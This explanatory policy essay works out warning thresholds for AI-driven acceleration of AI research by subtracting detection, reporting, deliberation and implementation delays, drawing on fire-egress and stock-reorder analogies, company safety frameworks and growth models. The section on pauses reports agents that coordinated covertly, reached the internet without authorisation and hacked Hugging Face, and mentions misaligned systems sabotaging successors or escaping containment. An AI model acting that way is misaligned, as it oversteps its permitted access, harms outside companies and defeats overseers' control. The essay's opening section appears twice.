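# Setting warning thresholds for AI acceleration by subtracting detection and response delays

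## What does it mean to set a warning threshold by working backward?

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do instead of people, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments, and deciding which idea to try next. It has grown quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own measurements from its work developing the Claude models. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The share of its R&D work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% over the spring and summer of 2026. At full automation, AI systems could do all AI R&D work without human researchers.

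The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The loop can turn quickly in software because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

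An explosion in AI progress may never happen. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It adds that the two sides hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the matter, and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The evidence so far is mixed. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August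 2026.

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. They need an agreed reading at which to start, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. The obvious candidate is the level that everybody fears. The 2026 study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* defines a "red line" as a limit that, once crossed, should trigger a big response by developers or governments.

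## What does it mean to set a warning threshold by working backward?

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do instead of people, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments, and deciding which idea to try next. It has grown quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite measurements that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made of its own work. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. The share of its R&D work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% over the spring and summer of 2026. At full automation, AI systems could do all AI R&D work without human researchers.

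The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. In software the loop can run quickly because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

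An explosion in AI progress may never happen. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The two camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the matter, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The evidence so far is mixed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

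Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Officials need to agree on the measured level at which activation begins. If that level marks the danger itself, the response will arrive late, by however long it takes. This is an easy mistake to make with a "red line", which *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response by developers or governments.

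*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) places a "Yellow Line" of early-warning indicators below the red line and asks for stricter assurance and safety protocols once a system passes it. Many positions below the red line are possible, and working backward is a way to choose one. It starts from the endpoint, the level of acceleration by which a response must already be working, and derives the warning threshold, the measured level at which the response process is meant to start.

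### The subtraction

The rule fits on one line:

threshold time = endpoint time − (evaluation delay + reporting delay + deliberation time + implementation time) − safety margin

Each of the four delays begins when the previous one ends. The table defines them and gives them invented lengths for an example in which the endpoint falls in month 24.

| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | Length in the toy case | Ends in |
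|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation delay | a capability or speed-up existing | a measurement showing it | 3 months | month 15 |
| Reporting delay | that measurement | a responsible official having it | 1 month | month 16 |
| Deliberation time | the official being told | a decision | 4 months | month 20 |
| Implementation time | the decision | its taking effect on AI development | 4 months | month 24 |

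The total delay is 12 months, so with no safety margin the threshold is the indicator's value in month 12. A two-month margin would make it the value in month 10.

However, nobody knows the month-12 reading in month 12. Evaluators get it in month 15 and the official gets it in month 16, by which time the true level has changed. An official who treats the report as current will think twelve months remain when only eight do.

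The rule also yields a date, which is not much use by itself because nobody knows in advance when month 24 will fall. Evaluators can instead watch for the indicator to reach a certain level. Converting the date into a level requires a growth model that describes how the indicator rises over time, and the result depends heavily on how steep that rise is. If the indicator doubles every six months during the second year, the month-12 reading is a quarter of the endpoint level. If it doubles every three months, the reading is a sixteenth. Faster acceleration therefore calls for a lower threshold, and growth to a lower threshold is harder to distinguish from the growth of an ordinary good year.

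Adding the delays assumes that each step waits for the one before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar chain of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that the steps may overlap because automated limits or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. The true delay is then shorter than the sum. But a planner can count on the overlap only if someone already has the authority to act on incomplete evidence.

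### Fire escapes and reorder points

Fire engineers do this calculation routinely. CFPA Europe's *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings* (2023), a guideline from the European confederation of fire protection associations, compares two times, both measured from ignition. The available safe egress time ends when heat, smoke or toxic gas exceeds what people can tolerate without being incapacitated. The required safe egress time ends when every occupant has reached a place of safety. The available time must exceed the required time, and the difference is the safety margin.

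The required time has four parts, and they line up with the four delays rather well. Detection time lasts until a person or a device notices the fire. Alarm time lasts until the general alarm sounds. Pre-movement time covers the interval in which people hear the alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do. Travel time is the walk to safety, including any queue at the exit. In the guideline's notation,

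t_RSET = t_det + t_a + (t_pre + t_trav)

where RSET is the required safe egress time.

The guideline's list of definitions starts pre-movement time at the warning, but its section on the calculation starts it at detection, which, read literally, counts the alarm time twice. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, for example by measuring evaluation delay up to the day a company publishes a result and then adding a reporting delay that is already partly included.

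The endpoint needs as much care as the delays. *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)*, by Cooper and Stroup, describes a computer program that simulates a growing fire to estimate when it will be detected and when conditions will become hazardous. The user has to give the program an explicit criterion for each. An AI threshold likewise needs explicit definitions of what counts as noticing and what counts as too late.

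Stock control shows the second step, which is converting a time into a level. Because delivery takes time, a shop needs to reorder before its shelf is empty. It does so when stock falls to the demand it expects during delivery plus a safety stock. Suppose it sells 20 units a day on average and delivery takes nine days, so expected demand during delivery is 180 units. If daily sales vary independently and roughly follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 units, the standard deviation over nine days is 5 × √9 = 15. A safety stock of 1.645 × 15, or about 25 units, then gives a 95% chance of not running out, so the shop reorders at 205 units. Its staff can act on the stock count without forecasting the date on which the shelf would have emptied.

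The warehouse calculation is simple because demand is steady, whereas an intelligence explosion by definition speeds up as it goes. A fire is a better model in that respect but a worse one in another, because people escaping a fire leave it burning, while a government's response is meant to act on AI development itself. A partial measure that took effect early could delay the endpoint, leaving more time for a slower measure to work. Simply subtracting the delays ignores that possibility.

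Both analogies fail in a serious way because fires and deliveries have records, while an intelligence explosion has no past cases. Fire engineers know from experience how long a person can stand hot, dry air: the table in CFPA Europe's guideline gives eight minutes at 100 °C and one minute at 180 °C. They have also watched occupants in real and simulated emergencies, though the guideline says exact values for the four times are still hard to give. A shop has last year's sales. For an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues leave even a definition precise enough to detect its onset to future work. The growth equations they use have a track record only at rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question. So no one can compute the safety margin from a standard deviation, as the shop does. Whoever sets it has to use judgement and should say so.

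### Davidson's two lines

The AI version of the idea goes back at least to March 2025, when Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought proposed a pair of numbers for companies to write into their safety policies. His note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), is labelled as rough. It sets the danger line at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every 12 months, it would instead halve every 4. Davidson thinks reaching that speed would probably require AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI R&D tasks, and that progress might be considerably faster soon afterwards.

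The warning sign is set at twice the 2020–23 pace of software progress. It is triggered when a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company that used to halve its training requirements every year would see them fall eightfold in that period. Davidson chose three years' worth of progress so that a lucky run would be less likely to trigger the warning, and he wants companies to measure their progress every two months. A company that sees the sign should pause development unless it already has certain protections in place, including outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions and security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

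2x and 3x are speeds of progress, so the number of months between them depends on how quickly progress accelerates. Davidson acknowledges that if progress speeds up very suddenly, there will be little time between the two thresholds and the warning sign will not work.

Some arithmetic that is not in Forethought's note suggests that the warning could come too late even if the acceleration is not very sudden. Suppose the pace of software progress starts at 1x and doubles every year. It passes 2x in month 12 and 3x, the danger line, in month 19. But the warning sign uses an average over the previous 18 months, which does not reach 2x until shortly after month 20, about a month after the company has crossed the danger line. If the pace doubles every two years instead, the warning comes about five months before 3x. The note allows a quicker test, one year's progress in six months, where AI is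 highly likely to be the cause. Under yearly doubling, that test would give about four months' notice. Most of the problem is evaluation delay, caused by the averaging that protects the indicator from flukes.

To catch a sudden jump, Davidson proposes a second warning sign, based on what AI can do instead of how fast progress has been. A company would test whether its models can carry out AI R&D tasks on their own. He sketches ten such tasks and argues that a model unable to do five of them will not significantly accelerate progress. The test has to be easy enough that a model that fails it could not plausibly deliver a 3x speed-up, but it doesn't have to measure the speed-up. If a model passes and the company still doubts the danger, it can pause, let a few employees use the model in a controlled trial, and decide based on the results. This sign can warn a company before progress accelerates,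 but it gives more false alarms than a sign based on past progress.

The proposal mostly leaves out the delays from reporting and deliberation, which come between detection and response. Davidson has in mind a company that measures itself and has promised in advance to pause, so reporting takes almost no time and deliberation not much more. A government that must first learn of the result and then debate it has a longer delay to subtract.

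### The pieces in print

A short search of preprints and the web, excluding forums and news, found no publication that subtracts all four delays separately, but it did find parts of the method. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to decide if AI capabilities keep growing exponentially. It recommends thresholds tied to "if-then" commitments, under which reaching a given capability or risk level triggers an agreed measure.

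The nearest match to this method is a remark in a mathematical paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In its model, improvements arrive at random, and arrive faster as AI gets better, until an explosion at which capability becomes infinite. The time left before the explosion, measured in units of the current doubling time, always has the same probability distribution, so a lead time can be converted into a threshold doubling time. For a twelve-month response to be in place before the explosion with 95% probability, it has to start while AI software still takes at least 5.59 months to double in quality. The paper's own illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already past that threshold. Li, Gao and colleagues caution that the figures are not forecasts and hold only if the model and its parameters are correct. Any endpoint that a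 government would choose also comes before capability becomes infinite. The main gap for the present purpose is that the paper treats the twelve months as a single delay, so it doesn't show whether better measurement or quicker decisions would shorten it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) divides the delay into the time to detect a problem and the time to act on it. It considers a leading country that pauses AI development by agreement and needs to detect cheating by a rival. In the basic case, the leader is safe if detecting the cheating and acting on it take less time in total than the rival needs to catch up. Computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so the catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. A combined delay of ten months would therefore be short enough on the first day but too long a year later.

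## Which level of acceleration should the count start from?

In some growth models of an intelligence explosion, growth becomes infinite at a finite time. Chan and colleagues work through a case of full automation in which the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. Chan and colleagues say this can't really happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

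The vertical point would be a poor endpoint even if it were real, because whatever a government wanted to prevent would already have happened. The paper doesn't give these figures, but its parameters imply that the pace would rise from 5x to 10x in about two months and from 10x to infinity in about two more.

A more useful endpoint is the highest level of acceleration at which a measure would still work if it took effect then. A government planning a security upgrade, a pause and an international agreement therefore needs a separate endpoint for each. The time a measure takes to set up is subtracted separately as implementation time, so a planner who also sets an earlier endpoint for a treaty because treaties are slow counts that delay twice.

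### Security, pauses and agreements

Security has an early endpoint because nobody can undo a theft. Once a thief has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), better security protects only the next model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's safety policy, recommends protection based on a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of research teams. Someone with a stolen model of the more capable kind and enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities. Google DeepMind is less worried about theft of the less capable kind because it expects the speed-up to come from several models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would gain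 less.

A thief can steal a model the week its training ends, well before anyone can see its effect on the pace of research. For security, the endpoint should probably be a model capability, because a multiple of research speed will show up too late.

A pause can help later than that, since stopping at 5x is better than stopping at 10x. But it leaves in place the capabilities the company has already reached, and it only works if people still control the machines. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI R&D may lose the expertise to find and fix problems, and that misaligned systems could sabotage their successors or escape the environment meant to contain them. They cite roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on cyber evaluations in isolation but coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging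 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shutting down a developer's data centres would not stop copies running elsewhere.

Nobody knows the speed multiple at which that kind of control is lost, so any numerical endpoint for a pause is partly a guess. The effect of a delay is easier to calculate. If a pause starts a month late, AI advances by three months of ordinary progress in that month at 3x, and by ten months at 10x.

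An international agreement depends on how far apart the parties are in AI progress. Chan and colleagues argue that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military R&D into a decisive one, and that this prospect could give rivals a reason to act first. A leader that expects to win outright also has little reason to sign an agreement. If a rival is six months behind, the gap is six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but five years of progress if the leader has spent those six months at 10x. The agreement has to be working before either side sees a gap that large, so it plausibly has to be in place at a much lower multiple than a pause would.

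### The lines on offer

The count could start from one of several existing thresholds. The best known come from the safety policies of the big developers, such as the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines another, self-sustaining acceleration, which begins when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities even if all inputs from outside the self-improvement loop, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing.

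| Line | What has to happen | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2x | AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the doubling lasts | Speed and its cause |
| OpenAI, "Critical" self-improvement | Either an AI agent surpasses the best human research scientists, or AI delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months | Ability, or speed |
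| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI development speeds up through use of the model, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Speed and its cause, with no number |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Ability and cost |
| Chan and colleagues, tenfold pace | Software quality grows ten times as fast as today | Speed of software progress |
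| Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration | AI accelerates progress without any growth in outside inputs | The source of acceleration, at any speed |

Chan and colleagues use the tenfold pace to show how far acceleration might go after full automation, and don't propose it as a policy line. At that pace, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

These multiples, which run from 2x to 10x, can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. OpenAI uses the 2024 pace, Chan and colleagues use today's, and Davidson uses the 2020–23 pace for the 3x danger line. If, hypothetically, the pace has risen by 50% since 2024, then ten times today's pace is 15 times the 2024 pace, and OpenAI's 5x is about 3.3 times today's pace.

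They also measure different things. A new generation of models usually benefits from both more computing power and better software, whereas Chan and colleagues count only software. Suppose each contributes half of ordinary progress. If software progress becomes five times as fast while computing power grows as before, overall progress is only three times as fast. Software progress would have to be nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast.

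### Could an outsider tell?

At present, outsiders mostly can't tell whether a company has crossed Anthropic's line. Somebody has to show that AI caused the doubling in the company's pace, which means estimating how fast the company would have gone without AI. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips could also raise the pace, and an outsider who sees better models coming out faster can't separate these causes without the company's internal records.

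Google DeepMind's automation level is harder to test than it looks. It concerns what a model can do, but an evaluator would also have to know what Google's research teams do and what they cost. The company itself may judge both of its AI R&D levels partly from information about its own progress at speeding up research. It has a fair reason, since it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI R&D than it does. But relying on that information keeps some of the best evidence inside the company.

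*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty across the industry, where companies often rely on private tests that third parties struggle to check. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the report released with the model, AI self-improvement was the only tracked risk category without an outside evaluator.

A tenfold pace, with a year's improvement arriving every five weeks, should be hard to miss if the company releases its models. But Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, and that a lot of automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. For a few months, the company might look as if it simply hadn't released much.

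Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest level to observe because it means acceleration that would continue even if human labour and computing power stopped growing, and in practice companies keep adding both. Whether fully automated research accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort (r). Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r need data on how companies divide their R&D spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. An official could ask for those figures, but would still need a model to interpret them.

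### Would action still help?

At a sustained 2x, a pause could still achieve most of what people want from it, and an agreement might too. Anthropic's line is therefore more natural as a warning threshold than as an endpoint for a pause. Davidson uses 2x in roughly this way, as a warning before his danger line at 3x. For security, 2x may already be late, for the reason given above.

OpenAI's threshold comes much later. The research-scientist condition is met only when a model can outdo the best people in the field. Under the speed condition, six months at 5x would produce two and a half years of ordinary progress before anybody could declare the threshold crossed. A pause could still prevent a great deal at that stage, though an agreement between rivals looks doubtful. At 10x a pause becomes risky, because a timing error of a few weeks would allow most of a year of ordinary progress. It is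 reasonable to treat 10x as the outer limit for a pause and to plan for something closer to 3x or 5x. Those numbers are a judgement about how much delay a government can tolerate, and no experiment supports them.

Google DeepMind's automation level is harder to place because a model might be able to replace research teams before the company has changed its work enough to benefit. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, full automation comes before the tenfold pace. A pause could therefore still help when a company reaches the automation level, but it would have to take effect quickly.

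Self-sustaining acceleration matters for policies that try to slow AI by limiting the growth of inputs, for example by capping the supply of new chips. Once AI can accelerate progress without more inputs, limiting their growth no longer prevents acceleration, though it may still reduce the speed. A government could go further and take existing chips out of use. But for a policy that only caps input growth, the endpoint is the start of self-sustaining acceleration, even if the speed multiple is still low.

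Officials also can't assume that a developer's policy requires it to halt development when it crosses its own line. When a Google DeepMind model reaches one of the AI R&D levels, the company must meet requirements for security and for a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must reduce the risks to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company or putting it to high-risk internal uses. These deployment requirements do not apply to further development, so the company can cross the line and keep improving the model. OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the evaluation organisation METR in which eight of twelve published safety policies contained conditions for halting development.

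Among these policies, Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" come closest to working backward. The company sets them "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, so that a model doesn't reach a critical level before the next scheduled assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert. This covers part of the evaluation delay but leaves no obvious time for a government to hear the result, debate it and act. The company may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it means the company both sets the alert and decides whether to reset it.

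### The lines may be too vague to count back from

The subtraction needs a starting number, and it isn't clear that these lines provide one. OpenAI's policy gives no test for whether two releases differ by a full "generation", and "several months" could be three or eight. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial". Even the best-measured trends are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a real threefold speed-up could fall within it.

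Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, and they can't yet say how best to measure software quality. Researchers can improve a model so that it takes less computing power to run, takes less to train, or does things no earlier model could. Nobody has worked out how to weigh these improvements against each other, so a threshold of ten times the growth rate of software quality is also unsettled.

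Even with a clearer milestone, it can be hard to tell whether a company that claims to have reached it has done so. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its long-standing goal of an "automated research intern". The forecasting service FutureSearch gave only a 43% estimate on a question about that milestone. The definition required a system described as "autonomous", and it was unclear whether OpenAI's system qualified.

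The count requires a level of acceleration at which a given response still works, not a definition of an intelligence explosion. Officials can set that level by convention, as they do with speed limits. They would choose an index, a baseline period and a multiple of that baseline, and accept that the result is a bit arbitrary.

Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind for automated AI R&D. An evaluator chooses a way to measure AI progress, establishes the baseline trend, and then checks whether a new model breaks it. The procedure is meant to set a common minimum that outsiders can audit, and any company can still set a stricter threshold. They say the resulting minimum covers the language of all three major companies, but they present their work as a method and don't claim to have validated the final numbers.

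A break in the trend doesn't prove that AI caused it. The cause matters less for setting the endpoint than for predicting what comes next. A government facing progress at 5x has the same shortage of time whether the speedup comes from AI systems doing research or from a burst of hiring, but a speedup from hiring is less likely to cause further acceleration.

The line could instead rest on what AI can do. METR estimates the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A government could draw its line at two months, about what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This would give a specific number, but evaluators would need tasks that take people months, and those are slow and expensive to build.

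Some of the vagueness is also harmless. If acceleration follows anything like the curve at the start of this section, 5x and 10x are close enough in time that confusing them moves the endpoint by only a couple of months. A dispute over the multiple shifts the date by more lower down the curve. A planner can run the count from both ends of the disputed range and start from the lower end if the difference matters. So the vagueness objection is right about the lines as the companies wrote them, but it isn't a reason to give up on the method. Choosing a level by convention doesn't ensure that it is low enough, however.

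### Where the developers say they stand

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with the company's newest frontier model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. According to FutureSearch, the model card lists both Google DeepMind's acceleration level and its automation level as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31% chance that the company will report crossing an alert threshold for AI R&D before the end of 2027.

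Google DeepMind is less confident about other dangers. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a summary in which the company can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching its critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information, or a lower level for stealth. AI R&D isn't on that list. He also notes that the company reached its verdict on AI R&D through a new "holistic" assessment, in which it runs a variety of tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks such assessments can work at a company with a strong safety culture, but fail completely at one that only pretends to care about safety.

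OpenAI's clearest formal statement on self-improvement dates from 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini and said that neither model reached "High", the level below "Critical". Its research intern announcement shows how much has changed since, but an intern working under human direction is much less capable than a superhuman research scientist. Chan and colleagues cite the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

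Anthropic's 26% figure is the share of R&D work done with only high-level supervision, and it doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. Google, for example, has reported using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, but still finds no significant end-to-end acceleration.

On self-sustaining acceleration, Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, judge that the productivity gains from automating AI R&D are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though they think the gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

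## How much time does the growth model leave before the endpoint?

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper contains a growth model that turns levels of acceleration into months. Its clock starts on the day a company reaches full automation. It follows one quantity, software quality, written A, which rises when AI systems get better at their tasks or need less computing power to do them. Economists use the same form of equation for innovation in general:

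dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software quality improves. E is the effective research workforce, which depends on the researchers' number, speed and ability. λ sets how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

Under full automation the researchers are themselves software, so E depends on A. If all progress consists of making AI cheaper to run, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and E = kA for some constant k. If all progress comes from more efficient training, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A in that case, and they admit that this may be wrong. Substituting kA for E gives

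dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, k^λ. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. This is the same condition as r > 1, because r is λ/β.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on how quickly software improvements alone have been doubling training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. A tenfold increase in pace requires about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues add up nine, for a total of 17 months.

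### The time between any two speeds

Counting back from an endpoint requires the time between any two speed multiples, which Chan and colleagues don't give. The formula here is arithmetic on their equation. Let M be the pace divided by the pace on the day of full automation. In this model 1/M falls in a straight line, from 1 on that day to 0 at

T* = 4.5 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β)) ≈ 19 months

and the time from a multiple M1 to a higher multiple M2 is

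T* · (1/M1 − 1/M2)

Half of the 19 months have passed when the pace reaches 2x, two thirds when it reaches 3x, and nine tenths when it reaches 10x. The figures in the table all come from applying the formula to the central estimate and to two other values of r, with β kept at 1.01.

| Months from | r = 1.2 | r = 1.39 (central) | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation to 10x | 31 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
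| 2x to 3x | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2x to 5x | 10.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 2x to 10x | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 5x to 10x | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

These are calendar months. On the central estimate, the 17 months it takes to reach the tenfold pace contain about as much progress as 38 months at the original rate.

T* is the time at which the curve becomes vertical, an artefact of keeping the power of A above 1 however large A gets. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares these models to the exponential curve that fits a population's early growth but fails once the population runs short of room. The formula uses T* because it describes the shape of the early curve, and using it doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite on that date.

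It matters a lot how early growth departs from the curve, though. Software quality has to rise about 17-fold for the pace to reach 3x, and about 370-fold for it to reach 10x. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So the 10x figure requires the equation to hold, with the same parameters, over an improvement approaching that of the last seven years. An endpoint of 3x is safer to calculate with because the equation has to hold over a much smaller improvement.

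Every figure in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect run from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The lowest estimate for pretraining at frontier scale is 2.5-fold a year, which means a doubling every 9.1 months and puts the 10x pace about 34 months after full automation. Progress of tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months and puts the 10x pace at about 14 months. Using a historical average for the 4.5-month first doubling is slightly inconsistent, because in the model the pace is already rising during that time. If the historical average is instead the pace on the first day, the 10x pace arrives after 15 months.

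A bigger problem is that the model starts at today's pace, even though going from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions would probably raise the pace immediately. If full automation immediately multiplied the pace by 5, the tenfold pace would be only 1.9 months away, because the remaining time in this model depends only on the current pace. We can't use the equation to estimate the size of the jump, because with λ = 1.40 it implies that a thousandfold larger workforce would work almost 16,000 times as fast, which is implausible.

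### How sure is anyone about r?

The estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094, another from 0.380 to 2.708, and the third from 1.069 to 3.212. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress never accelerates. At r = 0.727, with β as before, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last.

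Even the interval for r that lies wholly above 1 is of little help to a planner, because the tenfold pace arrives about seven years after full automation at its lower end and about five months after at its upper end. The long waits come from values of r just above 1. Li and colleagues prove a version of this in their random model, where uncertainty about the exponent near its critical value makes the average wait infinite and therefore useless for planning.

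Chan and colleagues list several reasons the estimates could be off. Computing power grew quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on specific skills or better tools for the model to use. More capable AI might also do research that no number of mediocre researchers could. Both omissions would make r too low. The measure of research labour is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, which misses outsiders whose ideas the field borrows.

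The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, their historical growth rates determine only the ratio. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but progress then reaches the tenfold pace after 32 months instead of 17.

λ = 1.40 is also a strange value. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord's account of the equation limits λ to 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplication among the frictions. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold pace takes 23 months. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r is 0.99 and there is no acceleration at all. The central case therefore needs either a kind of teamwork bonus or a lower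 β than the one it uses.

The step from A to E is equally questionable. If doubling software quality raised the effective workforce by less than about 65%, instead of doubling it, the central values of λ and β would produce no acceleration. This is easy to imagine for gains in training efficiency, where nobody knows how to convert a better model into a number of researchers.

r must also stay where it is while A grows, and Chan and colleagues accept that it has to fall below 1 eventually as progress nears physical limits. It could fall much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving some parts of the training process and not others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that step free, overall efficiency merely doubles. Some parts also have low ceilings: code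 that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at best become twice as efficient. A spurt could still carry the pace past 2x or 3x before it ended, so a planner can't treat a temporary acceleration as a harmless one.

### Running short of chips

The central case ignores limits on computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. If the number of chips stays fixed while the workforce grows a thousandfold, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to run their tests.

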